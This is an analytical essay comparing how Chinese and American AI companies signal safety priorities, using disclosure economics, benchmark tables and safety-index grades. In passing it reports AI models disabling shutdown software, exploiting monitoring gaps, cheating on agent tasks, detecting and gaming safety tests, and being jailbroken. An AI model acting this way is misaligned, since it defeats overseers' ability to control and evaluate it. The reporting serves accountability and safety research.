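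DeepSeek also had less to lose than a company with a closed model, because outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission. On October 28, a month before the commissioned report came out, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) described a Chinese safety group's tests of DeepSeek's latest model. The group found that the model could disable software meant to shut it down, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

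In the earlier example about inspections, a company gained 3 units of goodwill by agreeing to one. A careless company refused because inspectors had a 60% chance of finding embarrassing problems, in which case it would lose 10. If the company's weights are open, and outsiders would therefore find and publish 70% of those problems anyway, an inspection raises its chance of embarrassment by only 18 percentage points. The expected loss is then 1.8, less than the 3 it gains, so the careless company will agree to the inspection, just as a careful one would.

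By the same reasoning, DeepSeek and other open-weight developers earn some credit for publishing weights that they don't earn for the commissioned test. Once the weights are public, a developer can no longer hide what the model does, which is close to verifiable disclosure. The benefit depends on somebody testing the model and telling the public what they find. Publishing weights also carries a risk, because attackers can study them too.

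Concordia's commercial ties are a reason for some caution. It offers consulting, DeepSeek paid it for this assessment, and it wrote its framework for open-weight models with Zhipu, a DeepSeek competitor. A fixed fee removes the temptation to flatter one client in one report, but Concordia still has a reason to please clients who might hire it again.

### Moonshot's weaker hacker and Zhipu's later weights

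Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking abilities of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke. Like Tencent's choice of training data, this is an installment cost, because Moonshot will keep losing customers who want a strong model for security work. DeepSeek publishes cybersecurity scores, which suggests that developers think buyers care about them. Giving up a strength that rivals advertise is a more credible signal than giving up something nobody wanted.

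Outsiders can partly check the claim by giving the new model and its predecessor the same hacking tests. A lower score would confirm that Kimi had become weaker at hacking, but not that Moonshot intended it, since a company whose training had gone badly could also describe the result as a safety measure.

How Moonshot weakened the model also matters if people can modify it. Tse and colleagues cite research on "unlearning", in which developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Researchers restored the knowledge in some of the best-protected models by training them on as few as ten unrelated examples. If Moonshot used such a method on a model with open weights, weakening the model would inconvenience honest customers more than skilled attackers.

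Zhipu slowed its release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions, then widened access and opened its programming interface, and published the full weights only after completing safety evaluations. Zhipu said it was doing this because people could use the model for harm as well as good.

Zhipu's delay in releasing the weights is mostly a reducible cost. The company gave up some early adoption by developers, but before copies spread beyond its control, it could fix any faults its partners found. A careful company would value that more than a careless one would, which makes the signal informative. But waiting can also bring in money, because customers have to go through Zhipu or a partner it has chosen until the weights are public. After that, any company with enough chips can host the model and charge less than Zhipu does.

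This second motive is easier to see in GLM 5.4, which appeared in November. Zhipu says it plans to publish the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". Willison had to subscribe to Zhipu's Coding Plan to try the model, because the regular programming interface didn't offer it. Zhipu eventually published the weights of GLM-5.3, which makes the new promise more believable. But Zhipu decides when the hardening is complete, and it earns subscription revenue in the meantime. Publishing what remained to be fixed, or setting a date, would help outsiders tell whether the delay is a safety precaution or a sales tactic.

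### Alibaba's closed flagship

Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed. Closing a model protects against some kinds of misuse because the company can watch for suspicious customers, cut them off and correct faults for everyone at once. It also loses the company some developers who prefer models they can run and modify themselves, which is an installment cost for as long as the model stays closed.

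Alibaba also has the plainest commercial motive of the five companies, because keeping the weights of its best model private means that people who want to use that model have to pay Alibaba. American companies keep their most capable models closed partly for the same reason. If 90% of careful companies and 75% of careless ones would have made the same decision, it favors the view that Alibaba is careful by a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Alibaba can also reverse the decision by publishing the weights whenever that becomes more profitable, whereas a company can't take back weights it has already published.

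A Chinese company that closes its best model might also take a political risk, because it would be going against Xi Jinping's support for open models. Xi praised them in a July 2026 speech, which one commentator in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* took as a strident defense of keeping AI open. But Beijing was weighing controls on model weights that same month, Li (2026) reports in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*. Draft export rules that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 would exempt technology already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported that month. A company unsure what the final rules would say had a reason to wait that had nothing to do with safety.

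### Costs, motives and timing

The table classifies the measures by their main cost and gives the most obvious reason a careless company might have had for taking each one.

| Company and measure | Main cost | Another reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent: system card with outside tests | Sunk, for testing and writing | Reassures business customers |
| Tencent: less cybersecurity training data | Installment, from lost security customers | Its main markets don't need hacking skills |
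| DeepSeek: outside test with no veto | Sunk, plus partly tied hands | Others could test the open weights anyway |
| Moonshot: weaker hacking abilities | Installment, from lost security customers | Avoids blame for attacks |
| Zhipu: staged release of GLM-5.3 | Reducible, because early fixes offset the delay | Sells access before others can host the model |
| Alibaba: most powerful version kept closed | Installment, from lost outside developers | Customers have to pay Alibaba |

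Alibaba's signal is the weakest. Moonshot's is probably the strongest if the reduction was large and deliberate, because a company interested only in sales would have had little reason to weaken its product.

The companies also shared some reasons to publish. On September 14, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which adds the risk of losing control of AI. The committee wants clearer rules for how open-source developers disclose risks, according to Tse and colleagues. Officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. In October, the SemiAnalysis count brought the nine companies unwelcome publicity. Tencent's system card and DeepSeek's test both came out in November, when even a company that cared little about safety could see an advantage in publishing something.

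Zhipu announced its staged release of GLM-5.3 on August 14, a month before the new government framework and nearly two months before the news about the count, so the company is less likely to have been reacting to either. But the announcement came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, which gave every developer reason to worry about what its own models could do.

Apart from Zhipu's plan for GLM 5.4, none of the five companies appears to have promised to do the same for its next model. Tencent could make its system card a much stronger signal by committing to publish outside test results before it releases any future weights, including previews. Whenever testers found something serious, Tencent would then have to either delay the release or visibly break its commitment.

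## Whether silence and emphasis reveal different priorities

American AI executives talk about safety more than Chinese ones do, and it is tempting to conclude that they care about it more. The argument for that conclusion has five steps:

1. Chinese AI companies say less about safety than American ones.
2. A company that cared about safety would speak up.
3. The Chinese companies' silence therefore shows that safety is a low priority for them.
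4. American companies back up their talk with costly acts.
5. American companies therefore give safety a higher priority than Chinese companies do.

The conclusion could be true even if one of the steps is wrong, so evidence that doesn't depend on what companies say is a useful check on it.

### How much less Chinese companies say

On average, Chinese companies say less about safety. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of their releases. Of the companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), all five American ones had published safety frameworks by June 2026, and none of the three Chinese ones had.

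There are exceptions in both countries. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, sent the companies a 35-question survey in April. Zhipu answered it, but SpaceXAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

An executive's silence is also weaker evidence of carelessness in a country where most executives are silent. Suppose 95% of careful American executives and 90% of careless ones say that safety is a priority. Then 5% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones stay silent, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If 10% of careful Chinese executives and 8% of careless ones say it, then 90% and 92% stay silent, and the ratio would be about 0.98, which makes silence practically no evidence of carelessness.

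Test results differ from opinions because outsiders can often check them. Economists have a theory of when companies will publish such information, and it is the best reason to think a careful company would publish its results.

### Why silence can be bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that a seller who can prove a product's quality for free will usually do so, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Suppose the quality of each AI company's safety work lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and customers trust each company according to the quality they expect from it. If every company is silent, customers expect a quality of 0.5, so any company above 0.5 gains by publishing its results. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish too. The average among the silent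 companies then falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

Unraveling works only if publishing is free, customers know that the company has results, and customers draw the right conclusion when it doesn't release them. If it worked perfectly among AI companies, a company's silence would be strong evidence that its results were bad.

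Suppose publishing costs *c*, measured in the same units as trust, and a company of quality *t* is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Companies below *t* stay silent, and customers trust them at their average quality, *t*/2. The company at *t* gets *t* − *c* if it publishes and *t*/2 if it doesn't. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*, so every company with a quality below 2*c* stays silent.

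Raising the cost from 0.05 to 0.45 increases the share of silent companies from 10% to 90%. If the United States had the lower cost and China the higher one, American companies would publish nine times as often as Chinese ones, even though companies in both countries were equally careful.

Silence would also mean different things in the two countries. Silent American companies would have an average quality of 0.05, while silent Chinese companies would average 0.45, just below the overall average of 0.5. If companies above 0.5 count as careful, no careful American company would be silent. In China, 80% of careful companies and all careless ones would be silent, giving silence a likelihood ratio of 0.8. An outsider who began with a 50% estimate that a Chinese company was careful should lower it only to 44% if the company was silent.

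Worse safety work could explain the same silence without a high cost. If publishing cost only 0.05 in China too, but 90% of companies there had a quality below 0.1, those 90% would still be silent. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the amount of silence alone whether Chinese companies face higher costs or do worse safety work.

A cost of 0.45 means 45% of what complete trust, rather than none, is worth to a company. If that is $1 million, a report that costs $450,000 in work and embarrassment is enough to keep 90% of companies silent.

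Ronald Dye described another reason for silence in 1985. Some companies have no results to publish, and they can't prove that they have none, so a company with bad results can hide among them. Let *p* be the share of companies that have results, and suppose publishing is free. A company at the threshold *t* must again be indifferent, so *t* has to equal the average quality of all silent companies:

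*t* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

In the solution, the share of companies that stay silent is √(1 − *p*). If 75% of companies have results, half of all companies are silent. If only 19% have results, 90% are silent, and the average quality of the silent companies is about 0.47.

Dye's model understates how much an AI company's silence can show, because it assumes that having results is a matter of luck. AI companies choose whether to test their models. If a company has nothing to publish because it never ran the tests, its silence is still evidence that safety is a low priority.

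### Companies that hide their good behavior

The best companies sometimes say the least, a behavior that Nick Feltovich, Rick Harbaugh and Ted To called countersignaling in a 2002 paper. A person with an excellent reputation may avoid boasting because mediocre people boast to distinguish themselves from bad ones.

Suppose people assume that any AI company that advertises its safety is decent, and give it 6 units of trust. They judge a silent company by what experts say. If experts vouch for it, people think it is excellent and give it 10 units; otherwise they think it is careless and give it none. Experts vouch for 90% of excellent companies, 40% of decent ones and no careless ones. Advertising costs an excellent or decent company 1 unit, but a careless company would have to spend 7 to make its claims pass inspection.

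An excellent company expects 9 units from silence and 5 from advertising, so it stays silent. A decent company expects 4 from silence and 5 from advertising, so it advertises. A careless company would lose money by advertising, so it also stays silent.

Countersignaling probably doesn't explain much of Chinese companies' silence about safety, at least toward foreigners. It requires experts who know enough about a company to vouch for it, and few foreign experts know how Alibaba or DeepSeek makes safety decisions. A company would more plausibly stay silent because a Chinese regulator already thought well of it.

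Companies also hide good behavior because publicity could hurt them, a practice known as greenhushing when it concerns the environment. A company that claims to be green invites accusations of hypocrisy, and its customers may suspect they are paying more for a worse product. In 2017, Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond compared what 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District did for sustainability with what they told customers. The businesses publicized only about 30% of what they did.

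An AI company has a similar reason to stay quiet about its safety work, since its own test results can embarrass it. If this is why it says little, an outsider who gets a look inside should find safety work that the company never mentioned.

### Safety work that only regulators see

Chinese companies may have told their government things they haven't told the public. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) notes that Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The reviewers praised several practices that companies had adopted because of such rules.

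It is less clear whether regulators hear about the gravest dangers. In a July 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, its writer Irene Zhang said that the Chinese government officially doesn't test models before release for their ability to help make biological weapons. But she thought the country's internet regulator was probably in close contact with the companies and knew what their models could do.

The Chinese research body CAICT invites companies to register for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's safety benchmark later narrowed. In April 2024 it covered topics such as "Appeal for power", but ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination.

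A company that has been careful in private should have dated test records it can quickly show an inspector, while an indifferent company would have to start testing. The records would be most convincing if they covered dangers no regulator had asked about, since even an indifferent company has to obey the law.

The little evidence available points toward indifference. Lily Ottinger, another ChinaTalk writer, said her conversations with Chinese researchers suggested that they would make their models exactly as safe as the law required, because they were short of computing power. This is one person's impression, and the researchers may not speak for their executives, but they had less reason to flatter their employers in a private conversation than in a press release.

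### Safety talk that sounds American

A Chinese executive who called for slower development would be repeating an idea that many Chinese technologists consider hostile. In September 2026, DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote on his blog that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that readers overwhelmingly supported him. She writes that Chinese AI circles are starting to conclude that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates their American counterparts.

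Safety talk probably helps Anthropic hire people. At DeepSeek, a speech that sounded like Amodei's might drive them away.

Liu's post also shows that concern about AI can lead to different policies. He fears a future in which a few companies control the best AI and everyone else makes do with feeble versions, and he gives that as a reason for working at a company that publishes its weights. Someone who shares this fear could see open weights as a safety measure. But DeepSeek also gains users by publishing weights, so the policy is weak evidence that its leaders share Liu's motives.

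If Chinese companies were silent for political reasons, they would avoid talk of a slowdown but still publish technical test results, which are much less political. An indifferent company would not bother with either subject. For years, most Chinese companies published very little on both. Safety in general was not taboo, since Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. The political explanation better fits what happened in autumn 2026, when companies tested and restricted their models without joining Amodei's campaign.

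### Followers with fewer chips

A company whose models are well behind the best may reasonably expect someone else to encounter the worst dangers first. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One test, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured whether a model could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

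Chinese developers may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry have led them to compete on other kinds of progress. A company that isn't trying to build superhuman AI has less reason to talk about losing control of it. This explanation is weak for DeepSeek, which the Future of Life Institute kept in its index because the company has continued to invest in research toward superintelligence.

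Testing also takes up a larger share of a smaller company's budget. Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million a year for dangerous-capability tests is trivial for OpenAI, but it would be 5% of a $500 million budget. A chip shortage makes the sacrifice larger, although Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes the shortage as a managed condition and no longer a crisis.

If companies were silent because they were followers, they would publish more as they became richer and their models more capable. Wealth doesn't seem to have mattered much so far, since Alibaba is far larger than Zhipu but received an almost identical score in the 2026 index. The timing of the recent measures fits this explanation better, because they came after Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with American models. But the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month that Kimi K3 appeared, and it could have prompted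 a company at any level to act.

Hiring could provide another test. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) used job advertisements to infer the strategies of Chinese AI companies. The same method could show whether a company looks for people to test its models for dangerous abilities as the models improve. Outsiders would also want to know whether the company filled the jobs, since advertising a job costs much less than hiring someone to do it.

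### Customers who don't ask

Publishing safety results brings in little money if customers don't care about them. Many people choose Chinese models for their low price or for the freedom to download and modify them, and some prefer fewer safeguards. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk pointed out that the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 annoyed users, and that a Chinese company could attract them with an unrestricted model.

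Customers may also fail to punish silence. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information. If customers make the same mistake with AI, a company with poor safety results can hide them without losing much trust.

Even a careless company would start publishing if its customers demanded it, so a rise in publications after such a demand would not show that the company cared. Outsiders could learn more from safety work that customers never see, such as monitoring the AI agents a company uses internally. The 2026 index credits Zhipu with some measures to reduce the dangers of using its models internally. This suggests that Zhipu had done some real work while staying publicly silent, though the institute could not independently verify companies' claims.

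These four explanations account for executives' silence better than for missing test results. A careful company could have good reasons to avoid speeches about slowing down. It is harder to explain why it would publish no test results for years, especially if it is rich and aims to build superintelligence. The missing results are therefore moderate evidence that safety is a low priority, while the missing speeches are weak evidence.

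### Which American companies have made sacrifices

The claim that American companies back up their talk with costly acts is much truer of some than of others. Anthropic delayed its next generation of models when nothing had just gone wrong, while OpenAI's pauses followed dangerous failures of its own. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but promised nothing, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that Musk's company had a meaningful safety team.

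Even the better companies have weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. According to the index, Google DeepMind and Meta have joined Anthropic and OpenAI in doing so. The institute also concluded that the conduct of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI did not match their leaders' reassuring statements.

Some Chinese companies have made sacrifices too. Moonshot, for example, decided to weaken its model's hacking abilities. An outsider who gave every American company credit for Anthropic's delay would also have to give every Chinese company credit for Moonshot's decision.

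### Testing models from both countries the same way

Independent tests avoid the problem of silence because outsiders can run them even if a company publishes nothing. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark combines five tests, including tests of bias and of whether models refuse harmful requests. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected the benchmark's results in November 2025.

| Model | Country | Average of five tests | HarmBench |
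|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | United States | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | United States | 0.84 | 0.40 |

The American models average 0.92, 0.05 better than DeepSeek R1. The best and worst American models differ by 0.14, almost three times as much. Nearly all the variation comes from HarmBench, which measures resistance to harmful requests, since every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

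The sample is small, with only one Chinese model in the table. Stanford had not tested the latest models from Zhipu and Alibaba. R1 was also several months older than most of the American models, and all six are now out of date.

Newer comparisons often favor American models, but it isn't clear how much of the difference is due to the country they come from. The cloud company Ubicloud found that Claude Opus 4.8 did better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. All three of those models have open weights, but only DeepSeek and Kimi are Chinese, while Nemotron comes from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

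Ubicloud also found that models sometimes refused a request in the visible answer but included the forbidden content in their reasoning. A benchmark that grades only the answer would miss this. A company can avoid exposing such content by hiding the model's full reasoning from users, but not if it publishes the weights.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models, and its test questions are private so that developers can't train on them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), which appears to describe the same tracker, reports that open-weight models did worst. In Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026, another Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, was the easiest of 24 models to break. Attackers succeeded in 11.4% of attempts on it, compared with 0.3% on the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

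China has embraced open-weight models, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, so comparing Chinese and American models often also means comparing open models with closed ones. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the same tests to open and closed models from both countries. If open American models did as badly as open Chinese ones, openness would explain the results better than country of origin. Choosing to publish weights may itself reveal a company's priorities, but some American companies have made the same choice.

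Closed American models also vary widely. Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of two American models held up against attack, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

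These tests have become harder to interpret as models have learned to recognize them. The lab Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, writes that Chinese models went from having almost none of this ability to nearly matching American models within a few months.

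Even a perfect test would measure how a model behaves, which depends on a company's skill and budget as well as its priorities. A poor company that used a tenth of its chips for safety work might produce a less safe model than a rich one that used a hundredth.

### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The AI Safety Index is meant to measure companies' practices directly. For the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the results across areas.

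| Company | Country | Overall | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C | B− |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D− | D+ |
| Zhipu | China | D− (0.88) | C− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− (0.87) | C− | D |
| SpaceXAI | United States | F (0.65) | F | D |
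| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D− | D− |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | D− |

The index relies mainly on public documents, so a company that does good work in private can get a bad grade. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and others cover participation in international schemes run by the European Union and the G7, which doesn't include China. Using the index to prove that silent companies are careless would be partly circular, because silence lowers their grades.

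The institute tried to correct for some of this by giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation. This makes priorities harder to compare in a different way, because the institute says the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect rules they have to follow, not leadership of their own. Their grades may therefore understate how much they do while also giving them credit for measures the rules required.

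The grades in each area show how much the documents matter. The averages in the next table are approximate because each letter grade counts as the lowest score that earns it.

| Area | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
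| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The gap almost disappears for current harms, the area that depends most on how products behave and least on what companies write about themselves. This area includes benchmark results, reported incidents and military uses. Meta lost points there over children's safety, and SpaceXAI over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok.

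But this area may make the Chinese companies look better than they are. American journalists and courts expose many harms by American companies, and similar harms in China may get less publicity. This area also provides little evidence about dangers that haven't happened yet, which the American executives mainly warn about.

### Differences within each country

The American companies average 1.78 overall and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of 1.04. The gap between Anthropic and SpaceXAI is nearly twice as large, at 2.01, while the three Chinese companies are within 0.41 of each other. Nationality accounts for about 43% of the variance in the eight companies' scores, and differences within each country account for the rest.

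A company's nationality still helps predict its score. Of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese company in the index, the American company scores higher in 13. The two exceptions are SpaceXAI's pairings with Zhipu and Alibaba, both of which score higher than it does.

The index leaves out Tencent, Moonshot and ByteDance. It also came too early to include Tencent's system card, DeepSeek's outside test or Anthropic's training delay. Companies in both countries could get higher grades in the next edition.

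The evidence makes it fairly likely that Anthropic gives safety a higher priority than DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu does. Anthropic has made a sacrifice that a careless company would probably have avoided, and its lead in the index doesn't come only from publishing more. The evidence for OpenAI and Google DeepMind points in the same direction but is weaker. It is weaker still for Meta, which scored worse than Zhipu and Alibaba on current harms. There is no good reason to think SpaceXAI cares more about safety than the Chinese companies do, even though Musk has warned about AI since 2014.

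Much of the remaining doubt concerns safety work that Chinese companies may have done but not published. If one of them gave METR the access that four American companies gave it in early 2026, outsiders could learn whether the missing test results exist.
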